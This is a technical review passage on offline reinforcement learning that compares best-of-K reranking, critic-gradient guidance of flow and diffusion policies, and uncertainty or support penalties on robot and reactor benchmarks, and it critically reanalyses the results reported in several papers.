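Lin and colleagues argue that reranking makes conservative critics less necessary, because an imitation policy mostly proposes actions close to the data. Their test with an ordinary Q-learning critic partly supports this. Reranking with that critic averaged about 61% success, well above the policy trained with an IQL critic. But it never succeeded on three HumanoidMaze tasks, where the frozen policy alone had success rates of 13%, 2% and 8%. On the first and third of these tasks, the critic must have chosen worse actions than a random draw in at least some states.

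### How success changes with K

The sweeps used policies and critics from the end of training. The *transitive* critic in the second row relies on a triangle inequality, under which reaching a goal directly should take no longer than reaching it through an intermediate state. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

| | $K=1$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cube-Double, IQL critic** | 5.3 | 69.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
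| **Cube-Double, transitive critic** | 5.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| **Puzzle-4x4, frozen policy, IQL critic** | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| **Puzzle-4x4, policy trained with the IQL critic** | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |

On Cube-Double, increasing K from 1 to 2 raises success from 5.3% to 69.3%. Such a large effect is possible because the robot makes a choice at every step. Picking the better of two candidates changes the action distribution by only 0.19 nats of KL divergence per decision, but this adds up to about 39 nats over an episode of 200 decisions. Small improvements or losses in each action can add up in the same way.

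Beyond four candidates, success with the IQL critic falls by 15 points. The reported spread is between 1 and 3 points at each $K$, so noise is unlikely to explain the fall. Even with 32 candidates, the robot succeeds about twelve times as often as without the critic, and the fall removes only a fifth of the gain. Success with the transitive critic also falls by 15 points, but its peak is much lower, so the fall removes nearly three quarters of the gain.

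As a control, Lin and colleagues drew 32 candidates and executed one at random. Success was 6.7%, compared with 7.2% for a single sample. These rates should match, because a random member of the set has the same distribution as a single draw. The changes in the table therefore come from the critic's choices, not from sampling more actions. Every setting took about half a millisecond or less, so computing time is not an obstacle.

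On Puzzle-4x4, the frozen policy does best with 16 candidates. The drop to 76.4% at 32 is smaller than the spread, so this sweep does not establish a decline. Lin and colleagues write that success for the policy trained with the critic peaks at $K=8$ and then degrades, and they take this as further evidence that joint training amplifies errors. In their table, success peaks at $K=4$, with a spread of 10.6 points, and is lower at $K=8$ than at 16 or 32. The results are best described as flat from two candidates onwards.

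For the main comparison, Lin and colleagues chose $K$ separately for each task. With the IQL critic, each of the six values from 1 to 32 was best on at least two of the 30 tasks, but 32 was best on only two. On three of the five AntMaze-Large tasks the best value was $K=1$, so none of the larger values they tried improved on the frozen policy. Measurements of the same policy can also vary widely. On one of these three tasks, the reported success is 11% in the reranking column and 24% in the imitation column, although with $K=1$ both methods take a single sample from the imitation policy.

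### Do off-support candidates explain the decline?

Lin and colleagues explain the decline much as the EMaQ paper does: a larger set contains more off-support actions, and some of these are chosen because the critic overestimates their value. The false-positive model described earlier produces this rise and fall in success.

However, Lin and colleagues do not test this explanation on reranked actions. The drift experiment in AntSoccer and the measurements of CQL on Cube-Double both used samples taken directly from each policy, without reranking. They show that training against a critic can move a policy away from the data, but not whether the action chosen from 32 candidates lies further from the data than the one chosen from four.

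The two Cube-Double sweeps suggest that the number of off-support candidates does not fully explain the fall in success at large $K$. Both critics ranked samples from the same frozen policies, so in any given state they ranked equally many off-support candidates on average. Yet at $K=32$ one critic kept most of its gain and the other lost most of it. The critics' errors must therefore differ, and some of those errors may involve actions close to the data. Singh's contrastive critics misordered candidates in PointMaze even though most of those candidates probably lay close to the data.

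Selection also makes behaviour less random. A robot that has failed to grasp a cube will probably try something slightly different next time if it chooses between two candidates, but with 32 it is more likely to choose an action close to the one the critic scores highest again and repeat the same mistake. This could lower success without any off-support actions, but nobody has tested it on these tasks.

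Tests in a simulator could separate these explanations. For each $K$, one would record how often the chosen action falls outside the 95% region and how often a random candidate does. One would then execute both actions from the same restored state to see which does better. If the decline came mostly from choices inside the region, keeping the candidates closer to the data would not fix it.

### Cases where more candidates did little harm

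*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) tested reranking in a diffusion planner, where a second model samples actions that should lead to the next planned state. A critic scored 4 or 16 of these actions, and the robot executed the highest-scoring one.

On nine locomotion tasks, the average score was 83.4 without reranking, 83.9 with 4 candidates and 84.1 with 16. These are normalised D4RL scores, on which 100 corresponds to an expert and higher scores are possible. The results from Maze2D, where a point has to find its way through a maze, varied more:

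| | No reranking | $K=4$ | $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small maze** | 129.2 ± 1.4 | 133.7 ± 4.8 | 136.8 ± 4.3 |
| **Medium maze** | 146.3 ± 1.0 | 147.1 ± 4.1 | 152.0 ± 3.3 |
| **Large maze** | 203.1 ± 1.4 | 195.9 ± 4.5 | 200.2 ± 6.9 |

In the large maze, both reranked scores are below the baseline, although An and Zhou write that reranking improved scores in every maze. The gains in the other two mazes are less than twice their combined standard error, so they are at most weak evidence that reranking helps.

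The flat locomotion results are probably due to the proposal. All the candidates in a set aim for the same planned state, and An and Zhou suggest that this already determines most of the action. They also sampled at half the usual temperature, which makes the candidates more alike. If all the candidates are worth about the same, the critic's choice among them makes little difference, so a flat curve of this kind can't show whether the critic is accurate.

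Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used far more candidates. Their method, ADAC, samples between 50 and 200 actions from a diffusion policy at evaluation, and they report consistently higher returns than with a single sample. They illustrate this with one locomotion task and give no table of returns by $K$, so they could have missed a peak at a smaller $K$.

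Unlike Lin and colleagues' method, ADAC trains the policy with the critic and adjusts the critic's training targets according to whether an action leads to a better state than most of the dataset's actions would. It also picks a candidate at random with exponential weights, as Chen, Lu and colleagues did in 2022, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

This softer choice limits the effect of $K$. Adding candidates eventually stops changing the distribution of executed actions, as with inference-time pessimism, and search pressure then depends on $\alpha$ in the weights $\exp(\alpha Q)$.

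Soft selection can still do worse than choosing at random. In the earlier example, 5% of candidates are worth −3 but score 4, while the others have accurate scores that follow a standard normal distribution. With $\alpha=1$ and many candidates, the bad ones have a total weight of $0.05\,e^{4}=2.73$ and the good ones $0.95\,e^{1/2}=1.57$. The robot then executes a bad action 64% of the time, and the expected value is −1.5. That is better than the −2.8 from taking the best of 64, but worse than the −0.15 from a random choice. No value of $\alpha$ raises the expected value much above −0.12 in this example, whereas best-of-3 reaches 0.30. Soft selection alone therefore cannot explain ADAC's good results. Its critic also has to avoid large overestimates, or its policy has to avoid proposing the overestimated actions.

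### Adding a penalty for unusual actions

Another option is to keep a large $K$ and change the score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, combine the critic's estimate with two safeguards. They train several critics $Q_i$ and, separately, a model $\hat\mu$ of how likely each action is in the dataset. The score of a candidate is

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}\bigl(Q_i(s,a)\bigr)+w\,\frac{\ell(a)-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell},\qquad \ell(a)=\log\hat\mu(a\mid s).$$

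The first term is the critics' average. The second lowers the score when the critics disagree, which often happens with unfamiliar actions. The third, the *support term*, compares the action's log-likelihood with the mean $\bar\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of all the candidates in that state, so a log-likelihood two standard deviations below the mean lowers the score by $2w$.

Suppose the critics give a strange action an average value of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an ordinary action 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\lambda=1$, the disagreement penalty reduces these values to 0.90 and 0.70, so the strange action still wins. The support term, with weight $w=0.4$, can reverse this. If the strange action is 2.5 standard deviations less typical than the average candidate and the ordinary one is 0.5 more typical, their final scores are −0.10 and 0.90. The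 support term can therefore reject an action that all the critics overrate.

Wang and colleagues removed each safeguard in turn while keeping 1,024 candidates. Averaging their task-by-task scores gives:

| | Full score | No support term | No disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Locomotion (9 tasks)** | 84.0 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| **Maze2D (3 tasks)** | 109.1 | 2.1 | 103.7 |
| **AntMaze (6 tasks)** | 35.1 | 20.5 | 26.4 |

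Without the support term, performance on Maze2D collapses even with the disagreement penalty still in place, while performance on locomotion barely changes with the same number of candidates. Locomotion gives a reward at every step and may allow quick recovery from a poor action, but its datasets and critics also differ from Maze2D's, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 11.6 points from removing the support term, but their results for individual tasks imply about 23.

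They also measured how often the chosen action was unusual, which was not reported in the Cube-Double study. The chosen action was more than two standard deviations less typical than the average candidate in 0.7% of decisions with the full score, and in 21.7% without the support term. If the candidates followed a Gaussian distribution, random choice would give about 5%. The critics alone therefore chose unusual actions far more often than chance would predict. This makes Lin and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although the policies, critics and tasks were different.

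Unusual actions can also be good. On one AntMaze task, removing the support term raised the score from 6 to 74. But in the paper's main comparison, the full method scores 83 on the same task, so the AntMaze results may depend heavily on details of the evaluation.

Wang and colleagues intend $w$ to mean the same thing in every state, but they standardise only the log-likelihoods, not the critics' values, so its effect still depends on the scale of those values. If all the values in the example were 100 times larger, the strange action would score 89 and the ordinary one about 70, and the support term would hardly matter. Where the candidates' values are nearly equal, as they may be far from a goal, the support term dominates and the robot mostly imitates the data. Standardising the likelihoods still improved scores on all three Maze2D tasks by 11 to 48 points compared with using raw likelihoods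 at the same weight.

With the full score, the average result rose from 65.8 with one sampled candidate to 72.3 with 64, 72.8 with 1,024 and 73.4 with 2,048. (The set always includes one additional, fixed candidate, the centre of the policy's most probable peak.) There is no sign of a decline, but most of the gain came by 64 candidates. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the sweep without the support term, so their results do not show that the average would have fallen as $K$ grew without it. The ablation shows only that the term is essential for Maze2D at $K=1{,}024$.

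A comparison in GEM also checks the argument for frozen policies. GEM usually draws candidates from a policy trained to favour actions with high critic values. Drawing them from the imitation model instead improved Maze2D by 17 points on average, lowered AntMaze by 7 and left locomotion unchanged. A purely imitative proposal was therefore not consistently better when the score included a support term.

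### Adding a penalty for impossible plans

In maze planning, the designers may know exactly which candidate plans are impossible. Wang and Tsuruoka (2026), in *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generate usually 30 candidate plans, each a sequence of future states, and use a critic to choose one. The critic learned to predict returns from recorded trajectories, none of which passed through a wall. A generated plan might pass through one, and the critic has no training examples that would teach it to score such a plan low.

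The error can favour the impossible plan because a route through a wall is often shorter. With a discount of 0.99 and a single reward for arriving, a 40-step route through a wall would appear to be worth 0.67, and the real 100-step route is worth 0.37. Wang and Tsuruoka therefore select the plan with the highest value of

$$V(\text{plan})-\lambda_{\text{fea}}\,\Psi(\text{plan}),$$

where $\Psi$ measures whether the plan overlaps with a wall. In this example, the penalty has to exceed 0.30 to change the choice.

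The correction raised the score in the large Maze2D maze from 181.9 to 215.1. In the small and medium mazes it added only 0.8 and 1.5 points, which is within the reported errors. Wang and Tsuruoka attribute the difference to impossible plans being more common in the large maze. In their example without the penalty, the robot still reaches the goal but takes detours and slides along walls. Replanning after every action evidently lets it recover, but this takes extra time, which lowers the score and might not affect a simple success rate.

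This penalty is more reliable than GEM's support term because it uses a map of the walls rather than a learned estimate. A larger set of plans may contain more that the critic overrates, but any that cross a wall will still be penalised if the map is correct and the check covers the whole route. A learned density has its own errors, and a large enough search can find actions that both it and the critics overrate. However, the map comes from outside the dataset, and many robotics problems have no comparable rule. For example, whether a grip will slip may depend on friction that nobody has measured. The wall check also doesn't penalise plans that are possible but poor, so the critic still has to rank those.

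### Choosing K

Changing $K$ requires no retraining, but Lin and colleagues chose its value by running the policies in the simulator. Wang and colleagues also used trial runs to choose $\lambda$ and $w$. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for locomotion and Maze2D and 3.5 for AntMaze, and lowered $w$ from 1 to 0.4 or 0.2 over each episode.

Such runs would take many hours on a real robot. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between the Cube-Double success rates of 77.1% at $K=4$ and 69.3% at $K=8$, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 500 episodes with each setting. Testing six values of $K$ would take 3,000 episodes, or 50 hours at one minute each, and some of those episodes would test settings that fail.

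Choosing $K$ from trial runs also uses information that a strictly offline method does not have. Engineers learn which critic errors matter in practice, even if they use this only to set $K$. They could instead add the same episodes to the training data and correct the critic directly. A method that chooses $K$ this way combines offline training with a little online tuning, and a fair comparison would allow competing methods the same number of trial episodes.

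Reporting the success rate of the best $K$ also tends to overstate it, for the same reason that a critic's top score is too high. If six values of $K$ were equally good and each measured success rate had an independent standard error of 4 points, the best would appear about 5 points too high on average. Lin and colleagues chose $K$ for each task using the average over the same five training runs whose results they report. The resulting bias could explain part of their 20.6-point improvement, but hardly most of it. Choosing $K$ with some training runs and measuring success with others would remove the bias.

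The critic's own scores cannot replace trial runs, because adding candidates never lowers the highest score. Reweighting the recorded episodes works in principle, but the weights become too uneven when episodes contain many decisions. If the data came from the proposal, an action at rank $u$ would get the weight $Ku^{K-1}$, and an episode's weight would be the product over its decisions. The average squared weight over $T$ decisions would then be $(K^2/(2K-1))^T$. With $K=2$ and 100 decisions, this is about $3\times10^{12}$, so a few episodes would have nearly all the weight and the estimate would be useless. With ten decisions, as in a system that executes long action chunks, it is about 18, so the method may be workable for very small $K$.

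A second critic, trained on different episodes, can give a rougher indication. The first critic selects an action for each recorded state, and the second scores it. If the second critic's average score starts to fall as $K$ grows, the first is probably selecting actions that it overrates. A rising score is only weak evidence that the selection is sound, because critics trained in the same way may overrate the same actions. Tracking how typical the selected actions are, as Wang and colleagues did, also helps, although an unusual action is not necessarily bad.

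If no trial runs are possible, a small $K$ is a better choice than a large one, judging by the sweeps. With the IQL critic, $K=8$ came within 8 points of the best result on Cube-Double and within 3 on Puzzle-4x4, while $K=32$ was 15 points below the best result on Cube-Double. But this advice comes from trial runs on other tasks, and it would have failed on the AntMaze tasks where ignoring the critic worked best.

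## Steering the sampler with critic gradients

Guidance pushes each sample towards higher critic scores during denoising, so one guided sample can do as well as the best of several unguided ones. How far the sample strays into regions where the critic is wrong depends on the guidance strength and on where in the sampling process the gradient is computed.

### The target distribution

Guidance methods usually start from a reweighted version of the proposal,

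$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)} .$$

The policy $\pi_\beta$ maximises the expected score minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the proposal. The weighted random choice that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022 approximates this distribution with a finite set of samples, whereas guidance is meant to sample from it directly.

Suppose the proposal is Gaussian with mean $\bar a$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the critic is roughly linear near $\bar a$, with gradient $g$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

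$$\pi_\beta=\mathcal N(\bar a+\beta\,\Sigma g,\;\Sigma).$$

The distribution keeps its shape and its mean moves by $\beta\Sigma g$. In one dimension, with standard deviation $\sigma$, that is a shift of $\beta\sigma g$ standard deviations. Under the same conditions, best-of-4 moves the average action by 1.03 standard deviations and best-of-64 by 2.34, so $\beta$ sets the search pressure much as $K$ does. Guidance produces the same shift with slightly less KL divergence: 0.53 nats against 0.64 for best-of-4, and 2.74 against 3.17 for best-of-64.

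It is much easier to over-optimise by raising $\beta$ than by raising $K$, though. To move the average by four standard deviations, best-of-$K$ would need roughly 20,000 candidates, while guidance would need a $\beta$ only 1.7 times as large as the one that matches best-of-64.

### Climbing to a false peak

Suppose each action is a single number $a$, and the proposal is a standard normal distribution. The critic's score equals $a$ up to a false peak at 6. The true value equals $a$ only up to $a=2$, then falls at the same rate, so the action at the false peak scores 6 but is worth −2. Only about one sample in 3.5 million lies above 5. Gradient ascent can still reach the peak from an ordinary sample, because the critic's score rises all the way to it.

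Under $\pi_\beta$, the average score in this example rises from 0 at $\beta=0$ to about 4 at $\beta=4$. The average true value rises to 0.83 at $\beta=1$ and 1.20 at $\beta=2$, then falls to 0.83 at $\beta=3$ and about 0 at $\beta=4$. A moderate $\beta$ helps because most of the sampled actions stay where the critic is right.

With a different critic, following the gradient can be safer than best-of-K. Suppose the critic has a correct peak at 1, a dip at 2 and a higher, false peak at 3. Suppose also that actions above 2.5 score higher than the correct peak. Only 0.6% of samples lie above 2.5, but a set of 64 contains at least one in 33% of decisions, and best-of-K then executes one. A sample that follows the gradient in small steps ends at the false peak only if it starts above 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. This may partly explain why the robot policy in the next section fails almost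 completely under best-of-K but not under gradient guidance.

### Where the gradient comes from

A flow sampler starts from noise $x_0$ and ends with a finished action $x_1$. At time $t$, the policy network gives a velocity $v$ for the unfinished action $x_t$. A guided step of length $\delta$ adds a gradient $G_t$ with weight $w$:

$$x_{t+\delta}=x_t+\delta\,\bigl[v(s,x_t,t)+w\,G_t\bigr].$$

The difficulty is that the critic learned to score finished actions, while $x_t$ is still partly noise.

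The simplest method, QFQL, does not account for this and uses $G_t=\nabla Q(s,x_t)$. The critic was not trained on such inputs, and even an accurate critic's gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the best action is 0.5 and $x_t$ is 1.2, but the flow would carry it to 0.2. The gradient at 1.2 points down, although the finished action should move up.

Other methods first predict the finished action by taking one large step, $\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v(s,x_t,t)$. By the chain rule, the gradient is then

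$$G_t=J^{\top}\,\nabla Q(s,\hat x_1),\qquad J=\frac{\partial \hat x_1}{\partial x_t}.$$

QDPS, one of the methods compared in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026), uses this formula. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut called Q-Guided Flow (QGF), which replaces the Jacobian $J$ with the identity matrix and applies the gradient at $\hat x_1$ to $x_t$ unchanged. This avoids differentiating through the policy network, whose derivatives can be erratic.

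QGF only partly avoids off-support inputs to the critic, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to avoid them. The prediction $\hat x_1$ is an average of all the finished actions that could have produced $x_t$. At $t=0$, $x_t$ is pure noise, so the prediction is the mean of the recorded actions in that state. If half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, QGF takes the critic's first gradient at an action that stays in the middle, which no recorded driver took.

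The most exact approach, *backpropagation through time*, runs all the remaining steps and differentiates through them. This takes a lot of computation, and Zhou and colleagues found that its direction changed much more than QGF's when they slightly perturbed $x_t$.

Adjoint Guidance Flow moves this calculation into training. It looks for the pushes $u_t$ that maximise the critic's score of the finished action minus a cost for pushing,

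$$Q(s,x_1)-\int_0^1\frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{2\beta}\,dt .$$

The best push is $u_t=\beta\lambda_t$, where $\lambda_t$ measures how the final score responds to a small change in $x_t$. The training program computes it backwards from the finished action:

$$\lambda_1=\nabla Q(s,x_1),\qquad \lambda_t=\Bigl(I+\delta\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_t}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\lambda_{t+\delta}.$$

To smooth the result, Kim and colleagues average the derivative of $v$ over four slightly perturbed copies of $x_t$. A small network learns to predict $\lambda_t$ and replaces the critic when the robot acts. Each flow step ran 3.6 times as fast as with QGF in a speed test with a small robot policy, and about 2.8 times as fast on a real robot.

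None of these methods samples exactly from $\pi_\beta$. For a Gaussian proposal and a linear critic with slope 1, each method's shift in the mean has an exact formula. The table assumes $w=\beta=1$ and very small steps.

| Method | Source of the gradient | Shift if $\sigma=1$ | Shift if $\sigma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target $\pi_\beta$** | | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| **QFQL** | Noisy action | 1.25 | 0.31 |
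| **QGF** | Predicted action, without Jacobian | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| **QDPS** | Predicted action, with Jacobian | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| **Backpropagation through time, Adjoint Guidance Flow** | Whole remaining flow | 1.57 | 0.16 |

The target distribution barely shifts in directions where the recorded actions vary little. The practical methods shift further, and QGF's shift of 0.31 is about three standard deviations of the proposal. The Jacobian therefore helps keep actions close to the data, at least in this simple case. It also follows that one can't treat $w$ as $\beta$ or compare weights directly across methods.

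### QGF and best-of-K on OGBench

Zhou and colleagues tested QGF on 20 OGBench tasks with datasets of 100 million steps. The policy generated chunks of five actions in ten flow steps, and all methods used the same IQL critic. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five tasks per environment and ten training runs. The method in the first column takes a few gradient steps on an action after the flow has finished generating it.

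| | Finished action | Noisy action (QFQL) | Whole flow | Predicted action, with Jacobian | Predicted action, without (QGF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cube-Triple** | 18.5 | 50.3 | 60.7 | 62.1 | 70.1 |
| **Cube-Quadruple** | 0.4 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| **Puzzle-4x4** | 7.2 | 33.9 | 18.3 | 33.1 | 47.6 |
| **Scene** | 20.9 | 86.9 | 68.3 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
| **Average** | 11.8 | 43.8 | 38.9 | 48.4 | 52.9 |

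QGF has the highest average, slightly above the 51.1% achieved by the best method that trains the policy against the critic. Its advantage over the version with the Jacobian comes from Cube-Triple and Puzzle-4x4, and the 95% intervals are clearly separated only on Puzzle-4x4.

Gradient steps on the finished action do worst, even though the critic was trained only on finished actions, possibly because no denoising steps follow to pull the action back towards the data. In every environment, the best step size was the smallest one tried.

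The noisy-action gradient clearly over-optimised the critic. It reached higher critic scores than best-of-K and every other gradient method, but its success rate was 9 points below QGF's. Zhou and colleagues also measured the distance from each method's actions to the nearest action in the dataset, and this gradient's actions were the furthest away. This is more direct evidence of off-support exploitation than the Cube-Double sweeps in the previous section.

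QGF beat best-of-4, while best-of-16 did about as well as QGF or slightly better. Picking the best of four guided samples matched best-of-16. Zhou and colleagues write that best-of-K needs orders of magnitude more computation than QGF, but a rough count from their settings gives a much smaller difference. Their policy and two critics are networks of the same size, so if a critic gradient takes about as much computation as two network passes, QGF needs around 50 passes per decision, best-of-4 needs 48 and best-of-16 needs 192.

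The search pressure from guidance seems to add to that from reranking, judging by the tuned guidance weights. QGF on its own did best with weights between 0.02 and 0.12, depending on the environment. When the critic was also used to choose among several guided samples, the best weights were 3 to 12.5 times smaller. Adding reranking to a guided sampler will therefore probably require weaker guidance.

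Raising the guidance weight greatly improved success in most environments, but raising it too far lowered success again. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to actions outside the dataset's support, as Lin and colleagues did for large $K$. Zhou and colleagues chose the weight for each environment from nine values by running two of its five tasks in the simulator, so guidance has the same tuning problem as best-of-K.

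QGF depended more on the critic than on the proposal policy. Success fell on some tasks when the critic was trained on only a quarter or half of the data, but hardly changed when the policy was trained on those smaller datasets and the critic on all the data.

### Choosing the strength

Kim and colleagues varied the guidance strength from 0.25 to 4.0, measured relative to the size of the flow's velocity. They used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on 40 simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each task had its own critic, trained on recorded runs of the same policy.

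QDPS showed no consistent gain and sometimes lowered success. QGF did best at an intermediate guidance strength, but its results fluctuated. Adjoint Guidance Flow improved on the unguided policy at every strength. In three of the four task groups, its best strength was 4.0, the highest tested, so the sweep doesn't show where its performance would start to fall.

Stable performance across guidance strengths matters because a robot may face tasks that were not used for tuning. To test this, Kim and colleagues tuned the strength on all but one task in each group, then measured success on the remaining task. The figures are percentages averaged over the four groups.

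| | Strength chosen using all tasks | Strength chosen without the test task |
|---|---|---|
| **No guidance** | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| **QGF** | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| **Adjoint Guidance Flow** | 71.5 | 70.7 |

When the guidance strength is chosen on all tasks, QGF and Adjoint Guidance Flow are statistically indistinguishable. On tasks left out of the tuning, QGF loses most of its gain, while Adjoint Guidance Flow keeps most of it. Best-of-K barely helped in this setting, reaching 68.4% with $K$ chosen on all tasks. These results come from a single training run per method.

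### Searching without a proposal

The experiments so far start with samples from the proposal and move them some distance. In *Policy Agnostic RL*, Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested a method that does not start from the proposal. The *cross-entropy method* scores a batch of random actions, fits a Gaussian to the few best, draws a new batch from that Gaussian and repeats. It is a strong optimiser and can end up anywhere in the action space.

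After offline training, this search scored at or near zero on every AntMaze and kitchen task they tried. Their own method scored between 59 and 88 out of 100 on such tasks. It draws 32 actions from a trained policy, keeps the ten with the highest critic scores and improves each with up to ten small gradient steps.

The critic's predictions for the actions found by the cross-entropy method far exceeded the returns those actions achieved. In one kitchen task, where rewards were never positive, a critic without a fixed output range predicted large positive returns. The predictions were higher at the start of online practice than later, when the robot performed much better. Online experience evidently corrected some of the errors the search had found.

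Mark and colleagues also used the cross-entropy method to compute the critic's training targets, so the failure can't be attributed to searching at execution alone. The search may also have damaged the critic during training, as in the EMaQ experiments. Starting the search from a trained policy helped a lot, but their own method still did 42% better after offline training. They suspect that fitting a Gaussian averages separate kinds of good action into one between them.

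### A gate on the push

Sun and Cheng (2026), in *LRT-Diffusion*, limit how readily the sampler departs from ordinary behaviour. They train a diffusion policy with two outputs. One learns from all recorded actions, the other only from the fifth with the highest advantage according to an IQL critic. At each denoising step, the outputs give two possible means for the next sample, $m_{\text{all}}$ and $m_{\text{good}}$, with the same variance $\sigma_t^2$. Once the program has drawn the sample $x$, it adds

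$$\frac{\lVert x-m_{\text{all}}\rVert^2-\lVert x-m_{\text{good}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

to a running total $\ell$. This total is the log-likelihood ratio, the evidence so far that the sample is heading for a good action. The next sample comes from a Gaussian with mean

$$m_{\text{all}}+b\,(m_{\text{good}}-m_{\text{all}}),\qquad b=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell-c)/d}},$$

where $d$ sets how sharply the gate opens. The sampler stays close to ordinary behaviour until the evidence approaches the threshold $c$. To set $c$, the program simulates several thousand samples and picks the value that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceed.

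Sun and Cheng calibrate the threshold by simulating the same gated sampler that later runs on the robot. In states similar to those used for calibration, $\alpha$ is therefore the share of all samples that cross the threshold, although they describe it as the rate of false activations. They tested values between 0.1% and 20%, so the gated policy probably imitates the whole dataset most of the time. The statistical guarantee is loose for small $\alpha$, because with 5,000 simulated samples and 95% confidence, the true share can exceed $\alpha$ by up to 1.9 percentage points.

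Results on two simulated locomotion tasks show what the gate controls and what it doesn't. An action counts as off-support if it is unusually far from the actions recorded in similar states.

| | Return | Off-support actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Hopper, gate only** | 329 ± 22 | 1.8% |
| **Hopper, critic gradient only** | 363 ± 34 | 6.3% |
| **Hopper, both** | 366 ± 28 | 6.7% |
| **HalfCheetah, gate only** | 558 ± 111 | 1.1% |
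| **HalfCheetah, critic gradient only** | 598 ± 216 | 13.1% |
| **HalfCheetah, both** | 615 ± 252 | 13.9% |

The gate alone produces far fewer off-support actions, with slightly lower returns. This advantage disappears when the sampler also follows the critic's gradient, because the gate limits only the pull towards $m_{\text{good}}$. The table shows the setting with the highest return for each method, and other settings may strike a better balance between return and off-support actions. All the policies are weak. On the D4RL scale, where an expert scores 100, the highest returns are about 12 on Hopper and 7 on HalfCheetah.

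Sun and Cheng also derive a condition under which the gated policy is at least as good as one guided by the critic. The critic must score the gated actions higher than the guided ones, by more than a margin that allows for the critic's errors. Since guidance is meant to raise that score, the condition will rarely hold.

### Subtracting the critic's uncertainty

Penalising the score can restrain even a search that has no proposal. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, tested this on the start-up of a simulated chemical reactor. The controller sets the feed of a reactive chemical and the coolant temperature every half hour. They trained its critic on 95 of 100 recorded start-ups to predict the return from taking a chosen action and then following the plant's usual control practice.

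The critic is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a predicted return $\hat Q$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, which grows with distance from the data. At each step, numerical solvers search the full range of both controls for the highest value of

$$\hat Q(s,a)-\kappa\,\hat\sigma(s,a),$$

minus a small penalty for changing the controls. The solvers use only the scores and no gradients. On held-out recordings, the median standard deviation was 4.3, while far from the data it approached about 481. With $\kappa=3$, a typical recorded action therefore loses 13 points and a completely unfamiliar one more than 1,400.

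Chan and colleagues ran the controller on the simulated reactor with five trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise, for a total of 15 runs for each $\kappa$. Without the penalty, 13 of the 15 runs failed. The controller typically raised the coolant temperature to its maximum of 400 K after about ten hours, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. Far from the data, this critic predicts the average return of the dataset. In a state where the recorded actions are worth less than that average, the critic predicts a higher value for unfamiliar actions, which may be why the search moved toward them.

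With $\kappa$ at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, none of the 60 runs failed. Median returns were between 13,464 and 13,523, above the 12,327 of the best recorded start-up. The share of off-support steps in the first 20 hours fell from 42% at $\kappa=0.5$ to 7.5% at $\kappa=3$, but the median return barely changed, so many of the off-support actions were evidently harmless here.

The right $\kappa$ depended heavily on the *kernel*, the function that determines how quickly the model's uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With another common kernel and a slightly different training procedure, 12 of 15 runs failed at $\kappa=0.25$. With $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 2, the controller was typically off-support the entire time after the first 20 hours. At $\kappa=3$ no run failed, but the reactor settled 2 K above its intended temperature.

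Both kinds of critic predicted the returns of held-out start-ups almost equally well, so ordinary validation would not have shown which one needed the stronger penalty. Chan and colleagues chose $\kappa=3$ from closed-loop runs that used the same noise sequences as the reported results. They also always started the simulated reactor from the same state, so it is unclear whether this value would suit a real plant.

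## One robot policy and one critic: best-of-K collapses, gradient guidance does not

Kim and colleagues also tested guidance on MolmoAct2, a robot policy about twelve times as large as SmolVLA, and compared it with best-of-K using the same critics. Picking the best of four candidates cut the average success rate from 75% to 4%, while with guidance it was about 76%. They conclude that best-of-K selected unusual actions that the critic had mistakenly scored too highly. This is probably only part of the explanation, because four samples from the policy rarely include anything very unusual.

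### The policy, the critics and the test

*MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) connects a vision-language model, which processes the camera images and the instruction, to a flow model that generates movements. The LIBERO version produces chunks of ten actions, each chunk lasting one second. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the robot executed the whole chunk before the model processed new camera images. Each action is a change in the gripper's position, so small errors in the same direction add up.

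The tests came from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The standard LIBERO tests nearly repeat the training scenes, and policies that succeeded on them more than 90% of the time often failed completely when the objects started somewhere else. Kim and colleagues used five conditions: the original scene, moved objects, objects that look different, reworded instructions, and a changed background. Each of the four task suites had ten tasks, with ten episodes per task under each condition.

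Every task had its own critic, trained on recorded episodes of the policy. The critic is an ensemble of ten networks $Q_j$ that score the ten-action chunk the robot would execute, and its final score is

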